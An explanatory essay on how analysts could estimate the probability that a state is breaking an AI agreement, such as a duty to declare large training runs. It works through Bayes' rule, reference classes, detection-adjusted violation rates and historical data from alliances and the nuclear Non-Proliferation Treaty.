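# Judging compliance with AI agreements without a record of past violations

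## Why compliance judgements need a violation rate, and why AI agreements have none

Compliance assessment means judging whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Since the Cold War, governments have employed arms control analysts to judge from satellite images, seismic records and inspectors' reports whether other states were honouring their treaties. An agreement on artificial intelligence would require the same work. For example, governments could plausibly write down and check a duty to declare large training runs, in which a developer uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a new AI model.

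Suppose two states have accepted that duty, and an analyst in one of them receives an indicator of an undeclared run in the other. Satellite images show that a building missing from every declaration now has its own substation and a long row of cooling units. It may house a secret training run, a cloud provider with ordinary customers, or a run small enough to need no declaration. The analyst's minister wants to know how probable a violation is, meaning conduct that breaks an obligation, whether or not anyone finds out.

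Even a sharp image cannot establish on its own whether a state is complying, because the answer depends on how well the indicator separates violators from compliant states and on how common violations are. Analysts usually estimate that rate from how often states broke similar agreements in the past, but no such record exists for AI.

### From an indicator to a probability

A base rate is how often an event occurs in a defined group over a defined period. For treaties, the usual denominator is the party-year, which is one party bound by an agreement for one year, so a base rate might be two violations per hundred party-years. A prior is the probability an analyst assigns to a violation by one state at one time, before weighing the evidence in the case. It often starts out equal to a base rate, but the analyst may raise or lower it for reasons specific to that state.

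The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a violation, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. If 50% of violators and 5% of compliant states would build something like the building in the images, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. The posterior is the probability of a violation after the analyst has weighed the evidence.

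Bayes' rule connects the three, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. With a prior of 10%, the prior odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 10 gives 1.11, and 1.11 / 2.11 is about 53%. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher prior, and shows how strong the evidence would have to be to bring the probability to 50% or 90%.

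| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9% | 99 | 891 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 53% | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 81% | 2.3 | 21 |

Counting cases helps explain the spread. In a thousand party-years with a violation rate of 1%, ten contain a violation, and five of those ten show the suspicious building. Of the 990 compliant party-years, 5% show it as well, which is about 50. So an analyst who sees the building is looking at a violator in about 5 cases out of 55. At a violation rate of 30%, the building appears in 150 party-years with a violation and 35 without one, so an analyst who sees it is looking at a violator about four times out of five.

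Two analysts can therefore agree about everything the images show, yet one tells their minister that compliance is probable and the other that a breach is. They disagree about the prior probability of a violation, and a better photograph will not settle that unless it is far stronger evidence. Leaving the prior out does not help either. Someone who hears that the images are "ten times more probable under a violation" and concludes that the odds of cheating are ten to one has assumed a prior of 50% without noticing. Few people would defend that figure if they had to write it down.

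### AI agreements in December 2026

The United States and China have two AI arrangements with each other, and the US government has a third with six American companies. (The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a multilateral treaty concerned with human rights, is a separate matter.)

| Arrangement | Binding? | Measurable limit? | Who verifies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | None | Nobody |
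| US–China understanding on humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No published text | None; key terms undefined | No arrangement announced |
| White House accord with six companies, September 2026 | No, voluntary | None | Outside auditors are to assess each company's own controls |

The dialogue and the channel came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. On 26 September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In its own readout, the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to AI. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding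 steps rivals take to try to be more transparent with each other. Neither includes enforcement or verification, and she concludes that they are not arms control.

Even the idea of notification was largely undefined when the two leaders agreed to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first need domestic rules obliging its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without that threshold, if an AI agent built in one country shut down a hospital in the other and the first government kept quiet, nobody could say whether its silence broke the agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke on 10 November of widening the talks to cover practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US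 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but exchanging practices sets no limit either. Trump showed no wish for a limit. On the day the September talks opened, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that this was China's position too, in a post quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026).

The November understanding is even less well defined. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first has humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then in the same sentence rules out autonomy only for "major military actions". A small drone strike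 that a machine chose and launched would break the first version but perhaps not the second. No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so no document settles which version applies. Xi spoke about guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control in general, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

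An earlier agreement was better documented. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both the White House statement and the official Chinese summary included this point. This gives an analyst a written statement to work from, but still nothing to measure.

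Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so it is not an agreement between states. It is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026), and lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates enforceable security agreements with companies, objects that nobody can falsify such a sentence. The word "will"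 appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly.

That may be slightly too harsh. Near the end of the text, quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, the companies also declare themselves "committed to doing this", and outsiders could establish whether a company has hired an auditor or named a board committee. But the accord sets no numerical limit that a company must stay under. It also has no common testing method and no common government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two auditors could pass two companies on different standards. Companies do have a record on their own earlier commitments, but that record comes from firms under commercial pressure and should be applied to states only with care.

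### What a clean record is worth

It would be easy to write that neither power has broken an AI agreement, and to read the clean sheet as a sign of a low violation rate. Bayes' rule shows how little the clean sheet can carry. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that somebody finds an existing violation within the period counted, and f the false-finding probability, the chance that somebody finds a compliant party in violation within that period. The absence of any finding is itself evidence, with a likelihood ratio of

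(1 − d) / (1 − f)

For simplicity, this example takes f as zero and starts from a 10% probability of a violation. If monitors would catch 90% of violations, a year without findings has a ratio of 0.1 and lowers that probability to about 1%. If they would catch 5%, the ratio is 0.95 and the probability falls only to 9.5%. If nobody is monitoring, d is zero, the ratio is one, and the probability stays at 10%. The two US–China arrangements are in this last position or very near it, and are slightly worse off because, without a measurable limit, it is unclear what a monitor would be trying to detect.

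A charge counts as a formal finding only if it comes from a body or government that has decided, under its own procedure, that a party broke an obligation. The two governments often accuse each other, and an analyst could mistake these accusations for a record of breaches. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and China has answered that Washington wants to monopolize the industry, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Bessent, in the CNBC interview, spoke of dangerous Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. These are serious complaints about conduct, but as reported, neither government tied them to an AI obligation that the other had accepted.

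### Whether anyone could verify a Chinese commitment

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, thinks better drafting would not help. In September 2026 he said on Fox News that China had already rejected a slowdown, and that AI differs from the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union because nobody could verify whether China kept its word. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," the Associated Press quotes him saying. But in May, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he called limited conversations worthwhile and cited the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a success, although nobody verifies that commitment.

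In the terms used above, he claims that every likelihood ratio an analyst could obtain would be close to one. This seems about right for the Shenzhen understanding, because a foreign observer could see little evidence of whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely pressed the button.

The sweeping version of the claim looks too strong for training runs. An article in War on the Rocks, a US outlet on defence and strategy, notes that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial installation that consumes power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated supply chain. Once the parties have identified such a site, an agreement could require logs of its use. A further step would be chips that attest cryptographically to what they have computed without revealing how a laboratory trains its models.

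The same article also describes the limits of verification. One cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes, so a monitor who learns enough to confirm compliance may also learn how fast the other state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have used this trade-off between reassuring one side and exposing the other to explain why arms control in general is rare. According to the article, it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of computation could separate evidence of compliance from the secrets, against a determined state. The case against Sacks therefore supports only partial verification, with moderately strong indicators and considerable doubt remaining.

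His comparison also overstates how well verification worked in the Cold War, when it was partial too. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert; each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. The talks on a complete ban failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests because negotiators could not agree how to check them.

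The analyst still needs a prior. If Sacks is right, the evidence will hardly change the estimate, so the answer will stay close to the prior. If partial verification works, the evidence will have likelihood ratios of perhaps 10, and at that ratio the results in the table above range from 9% to 81% depending on the prior.

### The notification agreement

No AI agreement between the United States and China contains a limit that anyone verifies, so a worked example has to use a hypothetical one. An article in War on the Rocks describes such an agreement, which it calls a "deliberately demanding reference case". Each state agrees to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a specified amount of computation on covered chips. A run above the threshold is forbidden unless the state has declared it and monitors can follow it. The agreement doesn't cap capability, so either state may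 train a model as large as it likes if it meets these conditions. This arrangement can be called a "notification agreement".

Each country's laws would bind laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters, and require them to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for managed access to a site when the evidence suggested non-compliance. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

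The example works only if both governments expect AI development to continue, doubt that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and fear surprise more than they value concealment. The article states this assumption openly and does not try to prove it. If one government comes to believe that a large enough lead would be decisive, warning the other side becomes a disadvantage and that government has less reason to comply. A party's incentive to cheat could therefore change within months of a technical advance, which matters for the prior as well as for the politics. The example is also simplified to two parties, while a real regime would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

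The terms are definite enough to show what a violation would look like and which cases would be hard to judge. Training an undeclared model above the threshold on a hidden cluster is a clear violation, but hard to detect. If a state splits a run among several firms or countries so that each part stays under the threshold, someone has to add the parts together and decide whose run it was. Better algorithms may also let a developer reach a worrying capability with a run that needs no declaration, in which case its state has not violated the agreement, even if a rival state is alarmed.

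Even after such an agreement was signed, analysts could not soon estimate its violation rate. A decade of an agreement between two parties adds up to only twenty party-years. If the true rate were two violations per hundred party-years, and violations were independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in that decade would be 0.98 to the power of 20, or about two in three, even if monitors missed nothing. For years to come, analysts will have to take their starting figure from other agreements, and it will depend heavily on which ones they count.

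## Deciding what to count as a violation, by whom and over what period

The notification agreement resembles many older agreements in different ways. It would bind two rival nuclear powers, as the Cold War missile treaties did. It would mostly require declarations, like much of nuclear safeguards, and it would cover equipment with major civilian uses, like the chemical and biological weapons conventions. There is no reason to expect that states broke all of these at the same rate. An analyst who estimates a violation rate from past agreements therefore has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases to use.

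### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine English people in ten but benefits nine consumptives in ten. Both statistics can be true, and a doctor cannot tell from them whether to recommend the island to a consumptive English patient.

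The rules of probability allow almost any violation rate in the overlap between two classes of agreement, even when the rate in each class is known. Suppose that 100 party-years under bilateral treaties include 5 with a violation, a rate of 5%, and that 50 party-years under agreements on dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) include 15, a rate of 30%. Five party-years belong to both classes. Both rates are consistent with violations in all five or in none, so the rate for bilateral dual-use agreements, which the analyst wants, could be anything from 0 to 100%.

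Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main interpretations of probability face versions of this problem, including those that don't equate probability with long-run frequency, as Hans Reichenbach did when he discussed it in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). An analyst who treats a prior as a degree of belief still has to say why 2% is a more reasonable degree of belief in a violation than 20%, and answering that "states like this one cheat about that often" requires choosing a reference class. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard question is which objective facts should constrain a belief, and that choosing an interpretation of probability doesn't answer it. A subjectivist who accepts any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but can't explain to a minister where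 the 2% came from.

Forecasters who make many predictions at once can check them against the outcomes in many different groupings of the cases. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) treats this as a way to reduce the reference class problem, though nobody can verify with finite data that a forecast holds up under every possible grouping. The method can help a bank that scores a million loans, but an analyst who makes a handful of judgements about two or three states has too few cases to use it.

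### Choosing a class in practice

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Narrow classes of treaties soon contain too few cases for that. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements by who does the inspecting. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspect each other. The notification agreement relies on a jointly controlled secretariat, so a class of bilateral agreements with that feature would contain at most three of these mechanisms. Reichenbach's advice also gives no way to choose between two narrow classes when neither contains the other, such as "bilateral treaties between nuclear rivals" and "declaration duties that China has accepted".

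Another answer is to choose past cases that are causally similar, meaning that the same causes would have produced a violation: a similar gain from cheating, a similar chance of getting caught, and similar control over the people doing the work. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference-class problem this way, using Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation. The idea is attractive because a ban on underground nuclear tests, where cheating was advantageous and the seismic signals were ambiguous, may be a better guide to secret training runs than a friendly technology agreement signed last year.

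But it requires knowing why states cheat, and plausible guesses about how states treat their agreements are often wrong. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested three possible explanations for why states sign arms control agreements without ratifying them: the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, and whether the agreement is bilateral or multilateral. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap between signing and ratification. Failing to ratify differs from cheating, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason for caution when matching treaties on their design and assuming that the design is what matters.

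The remaining option is to calculate the answer with several classes and show the results side by side. For AI agreements this seems the best of the three, because the reader can see which class the conclusion depends on. However, the analyst still picks the classes and can keep adding more until the range includes a favoured answer. Writing the list down before looking at the evidence in the case removes some of that temptation. Classes also overlap, so one famous violation may appear in three of them and make them seem to agree independently. Averaging the results requires weights, and there is no rule for choosing those either.

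### The event, the unit and the denominator

Within any class, the analyst still has to decide which events to count. Under the notification agreement, a laboratory might declare a run two weeks late. A cloud operator might commit a technical breach by mistakenly leaving a batch of chips out of its logs. A government might hide a cluster and train on it. All three violate the agreement, but the minister mainly fears the third.

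The prior and the likelihood ratio also have to refer to the same event. The ratio of 10 for the suspicious building compares states that are hiding a run with states that are not. If 10% of party-years contain some breach but only 2% contain deliberate concealment, the right prior is 2%, and the posterior is about 17%. An analyst who starts from 10% gets 53%, because that prior also includes breaches such as late paperwork.

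An analyst can record two kinds of event separately from deliberate violations. The first is a private laboratory training an undeclared model without its government's knowledge. The government has at least failed to enforce its law, but that is weak evidence of its intentions. The second is a state leaving an agreement under the exit clause. The state has not violated the agreement, even though its rival loses the same protection as it would after a violation.

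The choice of unit and denominator can matter even more. Suppose a version of the agreement has twenty parties and has run for ten years, giving 200 party-years. Twelve party-years contain a late declaration, four others contain a technical breach, and in another four one state hides a training programme. Only five of the parties have enough chips to do a run above the threshold. Assume for now that monitors eventually learned of all these events.

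| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Party-years with any breach | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Party-years with deliberate concealment | 4 / 200 | 2% |
| New concealments per party-year | 1 / 200 | 0.5% |
| Party-years with concealment, capable parties only | 4 / 50 | 8% |
| Parties that ever concealed a run | 1 / 20 | 5% |
| Capable parties that ever concealed a run | 1 / 5 | 20% |
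| Agreements with at least one concealment | 1 / 1 | 100% |

Every line correctly describes the same history. A minister asking whether a capable state is currently hiding a run needs the 8% figure. The rate of new concealments instead measures how likely a party is to start cheating in a given year. Multiplying that rate by the average length of a violation gives roughly the share of party-years in violation (0.5% a year times four years is 2%). A state that can hide a programme for a decade is therefore more worrying than its rate of new violations suggests.

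It is sensible to leave parties that could not cheat out of the violation rate. If fifteen of twenty states lack the chips, their compliance is not evidence that the other five are showing restraint. Leaving out parties that did not want to cheat is riskier because motives are hard to observe. An analyst may decide that a state was motivated to cheat because it was later found to have cheated, which automatically raises the rate. A criterion fixed in advance, such as the number of advanced chips in the country, avoids this.

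Even determining which states a treaty binds takes some care. Sánchez García and colleagues count 33 states that have signed but not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons sales between countries, but they add that current United Nations records show 25. Signatories that never ratified are not bound by all of the treaty's obligations, so counting their years as years of compliance would overstate how well the treaty was kept.

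A violation rate needs a length of time attached to it. If 2% of parties begin a violation each year, and the years are independent, a given party has about an 18% chance of doing so within ten years. The analyst must also decide how far back to look. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, count 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Because recent verified agreements are so scarce, a larger sample has to include those from the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had unusual reasons to cooperate.

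### How often allies keep their word

Political scientists have spent more than four decades measuring how often states honour their alliances in war. The evidence is unusually public, since anyone can see whether a war has started and whether an ally has joined it. Yet their estimates have ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters of the time.

Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, traces how estimates of alliance reliability have changed. Alan Sabrosky, whose study covered 1816 to 1965, found that states honoured 27% of the alliances that were tested by war (Storm's main text gives 27%, but a footnote gives 20%). Randolph Siverson and Joel King found 23%. In 2000, Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell found 74.5% for 1816 to 1945, and Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, again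 found about 75%. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003 and found 50% overall and 41% for defence pacts alone. An analyst borrowing a breach rate from this literature could choose 73%, 25.5% or 50%, depending on the study.

Much of the jump from 27% to 74.5% comes from defining obligations differently. The early studies measured whether a state fought beside its ally. But many alliances commit the parties only to consult, to stay neutral or not to attack each other. Others require help only against a certain enemy or in a certain region. Leeds, Long and Mitchell read the treaties and checked whether each state had done what it had promised in the circumstances that arose.

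Whether a war tests an ally's reliability can depend on the text of the treaty, as Pakistan's 1971 war with India shows. Pakistan and the United States both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), but the American promise under that treaty covered only communist aggression, so India's attack did not trigger it. Storm notes that a bilateral agreement of 1959 did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence in the same conflict. The war therefore tests American reliability under the 1959 agreement but not under the SEATO treaty, and a researcher who codes the 1959 agreement has to ask whether the United States broke its word.

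The fall from 74.5% to 50% is due more to the period studied. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the 2000 study's approach, added the years after 1945 and found a sharp difference between the earlier and later periods. If each period had supplied half the cases and the earlier rate had stayed at 75%, the later rate would have to be 25% to produce an average of 50%, and that average would not describe either period.

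All of these studies count only alliances that faced a war. They leave out alliances that deterred every attack, and Storm argues that this skews the result, especially since 1945, when wars between states have been fairly rare. Nieman and Gibler, writing for the blog *Political Violence at a Glance*, describe the opposite error. Alliances in peaceful regions seldom break because nobody calls on them, and democracies may look like better allies only because their promises are so rarely tested. The rate of violations per test therefore measures something different from the rate per year. For a state with the chips, the secrecy and a strong reason to conceal a run, the rate per test is closer to what the analyst needs, but applying it to every party in every year would greatly overstate cheating.

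Finally, the studies code support as a yes or a no. According to the data behind the 2018 study, the United States has not honoured a single alliance commitment in war since 1945, which is hard to reconcile with how many of its alliances have lasted. Storm's test case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands that Taiwan held. The United States reinforced its fleet and escorted supply ships but did not go to war with China, so a definition that requires fighting leaves this help out. Storm concludes that alliances are probably more reliable than the published rates imply. This is persuasive for the American case, but if a looser definition counts any assistance as keeping the promise, hardly any state will ever break one.

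### From findings to violations

A hidden training run has to be found before anyone can count it as a violation, whereas an ally's failure to join a war is plain to see. Most of what an analyst can count under a verified agreement is formal findings of violation, which miss some violators and wrongly include some compliant parties.

A short formula connects the two. Here f is the rate of findings, p the rate of violations, d the detection probability and a the false-finding probability, all for the same period:

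f = p·d + (1 − p)·a

The first term is the share of parties that are in violation and get caught. The second is the share that comply and receive a finding anyway. Collecting the terms with p gives f = a + p·(d − a), and therefore

p = (f − a) / (d − a)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose inspectors issue findings against 2% of parties a year and the false-finding probability is 0.5%. If they catch 40% of violations, the true violation rate is 1.5 / 39.5, or 3.8%. If they catch 20%, it is 1.5 / 19.5, or 7.7%. The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions, keeping findings at 2%.

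| Detection probability | Violation rate if a = 0 | If a = 0.5% | If a = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 5% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 7.7% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 40% | 33% | 14% |

The same 2% is compatible with both almost universal compliance and cheating by two in five parties. In the 3.8% case, compliant parties are so numerous that they receive about a quarter of all findings, even though the probability of a false finding is only half a percent. If the analyst assumes a false-finding probability above 2%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumptions do not fit the record.

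The rate of findings is itself uncertain when there are few cases. Four findings in 200 party-years is a rate of 2%, but a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%. With d at 40% and a at 0.5%, the violation rate could then be anywhere from about zero to 11%, even with no uncertainty about detection.

Mixing periods causes a less obvious mistake. If monitors have a 5% chance each year of finding a continuing violation, they have about a 40% chance of finding it within ten years. If the annual rate of findings is 2% and none are false, dividing it by the annual detection probability gives a violation rate of 40%, but dividing it by the ten-year probability gives only about 5%.

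d is seldom known. Calculating it from experience would require a count of all violations, including those nobody found, which is the number the analyst is trying to estimate. Defectors, opened archives and changes of government reveal some old violations, usually years later and only in some countries. Exercises in which one team hides something and another looks for it measure detection of that team's scheme, but a real violator can study the monitoring system and choose the method it handles worst. Detection probability also varies by type of violation within the same agreement. Under the notification agreement, monitors would probably catch most late declarations and miss many runs split among several firms. Applying the average to both would make deliberate cheating look rarer than it is.

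For political reasons, states can also detect fewer violations than a treaty's text would allow. Some treaties let a party that suspects another of a violation demand a formal challenge inspection, but Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have not done so when a great power backed the violator. Tefera and colleagues report that nearly 40% of the 128 arms control agreements they examined have no oversight arrangement, so a clean record under one of those agreements reflects whatever foreign intelligence services happened to notice and chose to publish.

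### What the Alva Myrdal Centre's data record

The 128 agreements come from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, the most obvious place to look for a ready-made violation rate. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* page describes a collection of arms control agreements going back to 1817, which the centre first released in June 2024 and expanded in June 2025. In its annual report for 2025, the centre lists the datasets in the second version, which cover weapons and facilities, consultation mechanisms, "demonstrated compliance" and "verified compliance".

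The last two names could mislead readers because they refer to the means of checking that an agreement provides. A treaty appears under "verified compliance" because it gives somebody the right to verify, whether or not its parties complied. Tefera and colleagues explain that verified compliance involves inspectors with access rights, demonstrated compliance means that states report on themselves, and consultation lets parties raise concerns without any binding procedure. The variables for each verification mechanism include the type of inspector, the level of access and the purpose of the check.

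None of the datasets the centre lists is a record of violations. The researchers who used the data at a two-day event in April 2026 studied ratification, inspectors and treaty design. The centre is building a separate database of inducements and sanctions in nuclear arms control. That may eventually help locate disputes, but governments impose sanctions for many reasons, and imposing one is not the same as finding that a violation occurred.

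The collection is still useful for the denominator. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page charts commitments per country and year, treaty withdrawals, and how many eligible states have not joined particular treaties. An analyst could use such data to count party-years and separate lawful withdrawals from breaches. The exact counts need checking against the edition in use, because Chennery and colleagues assign the 99 verification mechanisms to 31 agreements, while Leklem and Maheshwari assign the same number to 33.

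The same data do not yield a detection probability. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 by combining six features, including the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, gets 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention gets 18.82. These scores are not the percentages of violations that inspectors would catch, because the researchers chose the weights, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and did not test the scores against known cases of cheating. At most, an analyst can use them to judge which agreements probably had a better chance of exposing a violator. An analyst who wants a list of actual violations has to compile it agreement by agreement from the decisions of inspectorates and governments.

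## Violation rates from nuclear agreements

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire them, and in Article III to accept safeguards, which are inspections and record checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places the state has not declared.

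Like the NPT, the notification agreement would rely on declarations that an international body checks, and the main worry would again be activity at an undeclared site. The NPT is therefore a natural place to look for a violation rate, but the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that the treaty has no mechanism for deciding whether a state has violated it, and that neither the UN Security Council nor the General Assembly is responsible for doing so. The closest substitute is a finding by the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of 35 states, that a country is in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Such a finding concerns declarations and cooperation with inspectors, so the Board can make one against a state that isn't trying to build a bomb.

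### Two lists of violators

An analyst can count either the states that historians believe pursued weapons or the states that the IAEA Board of Governors has found in non-compliance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, follows a dataset from Harvard's Belfer Center and names seven non-nuclear-weapon states that pursued a bomb while party to the NPT. The Board has made findings against six states, only five of which are among Baker's seven.

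| State | Pursued weapons while a party, per Baker | Board finding | How the activity came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Yes | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| North Korea | Yes | 1993 | IAEA measurements of plutonium |
| Libya | Yes | 2004 | Libya's own disclosure, under Western pressure |
| Iran | Yes | 2005 and 2025 | An exile group's press conference in 2002 |
| Syria | Yes | 2011 | Israel's bombing of a reactor in 2007 |
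| South Korea | Yes | None | US intelligence in the 1970s |
| Yugoslavia | Yes | None | Accounts published after the country broke up |
| Romania | No | 1992 | A new government's disclosure |

After Nicolae Ceaușescu fell, Romania's new government invited inspectors in and revealed that scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. A bomb needs several kilograms, but the Board still found non-compliance, and Romania did not contest the finding. Yugoslavia had a weapons programme, but the country no longer existed by the time researchers described the programme in detail, so the Board had no government to charge.

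South Korea appears on Baker's list because of its programme in the 1970s, when it tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium and gave up under American pressure. Its better-known trouble with the IAEA came in 2004, when the government disclosed that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in 1982. Soon afterwards, inspectors looked into unreported experiments in Egypt. Baker classes both countries' undeclared work as small-scale research that was not part of a weapons programme. The Board's chairman called the South Korean failures a matter of serious concern but noted the small quantities and the government's cooperation. The Board made no finding against either country.

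The amount of plutonium cannot fully explain why the Board found Romania in non-compliance but not South Korea, since South Korea had separated roughly seven times as much. Romania's new leaders had reason to welcome a verdict against the dictator they had replaced, while South Korea's government had its own reputation to protect and powerful allies on the Board. Whatever its reasons, the Board knew of breaches in South Korea and Egypt and chose not to call them non-compliance. A count of formal findings therefore misses some violations that inspectors detected, as well as those they never saw.

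Some of the findings are also more disputed than others. Libya and Romania accepted the findings against them. Iraq first denied its enrichment programme, then admitted much of it in July 1991. North Korea and Iran rejected the findings against them. Syria still maintained that the bombed building had nothing to do with nuclear work when the Board voted against Syria by 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China were among the six countries that voted no.

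### Three rates from one history

The NPT has been joined by 191 states, 186 of them as non-nuclear-weapon states. This count includes North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal some parties do not accept as valid. Membership grew from a few dozen states in 1970 to nearly all 191 by the late 1990s. Adding up the years since each state joined gives between 8,500 and 9,000 party-years, and the table uses 8,700.

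| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| What share of parties ever pursued a weapon while bound by the treaty? | 7 / 186 | 3.8% |
| How many weapons programmes were there per party-year? | 7 / 8,700 | 0.08% |
| Among parties that had ever shown interest in nuclear weapons, what share pursued one while bound? | 7 / about 22 | about 32% |

The 3.8% rate is the chance that a state picked at random from the membership has run a programme at some point since joining. The 0.08% rate is close to the chance that an average party starts a programme in a given year, but it is slightly too high because South Korea had started before it ratified. The chance that an average party is running a programme now differs from both. If the seven programmes lasted twelve years on average while their states were parties, they covered 84 party-years, or about 1% of the total, which is twelve times the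 yearly rate.

The 32% figure is the least certain of the three. Researchers disagree about what counts as interest in nuclear weapons, and reasonable lists contain 20 to 25 states after removing those that never joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, which puts the rate between 28% and 35%. The figure is also partly circular, because some of these states' interest became known only when their programmes were exposed. But it is the only one of the three that leaves out the many countries that never considered building a bomb.

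The average NPT party is a poor model for the United States or China, which would both have the chips and the motive to conceal a large training run. Most of the 186 states have little or no nuclear industry. If 60 of them could realistically have attempted a weapon, the share that did would be about 12%.

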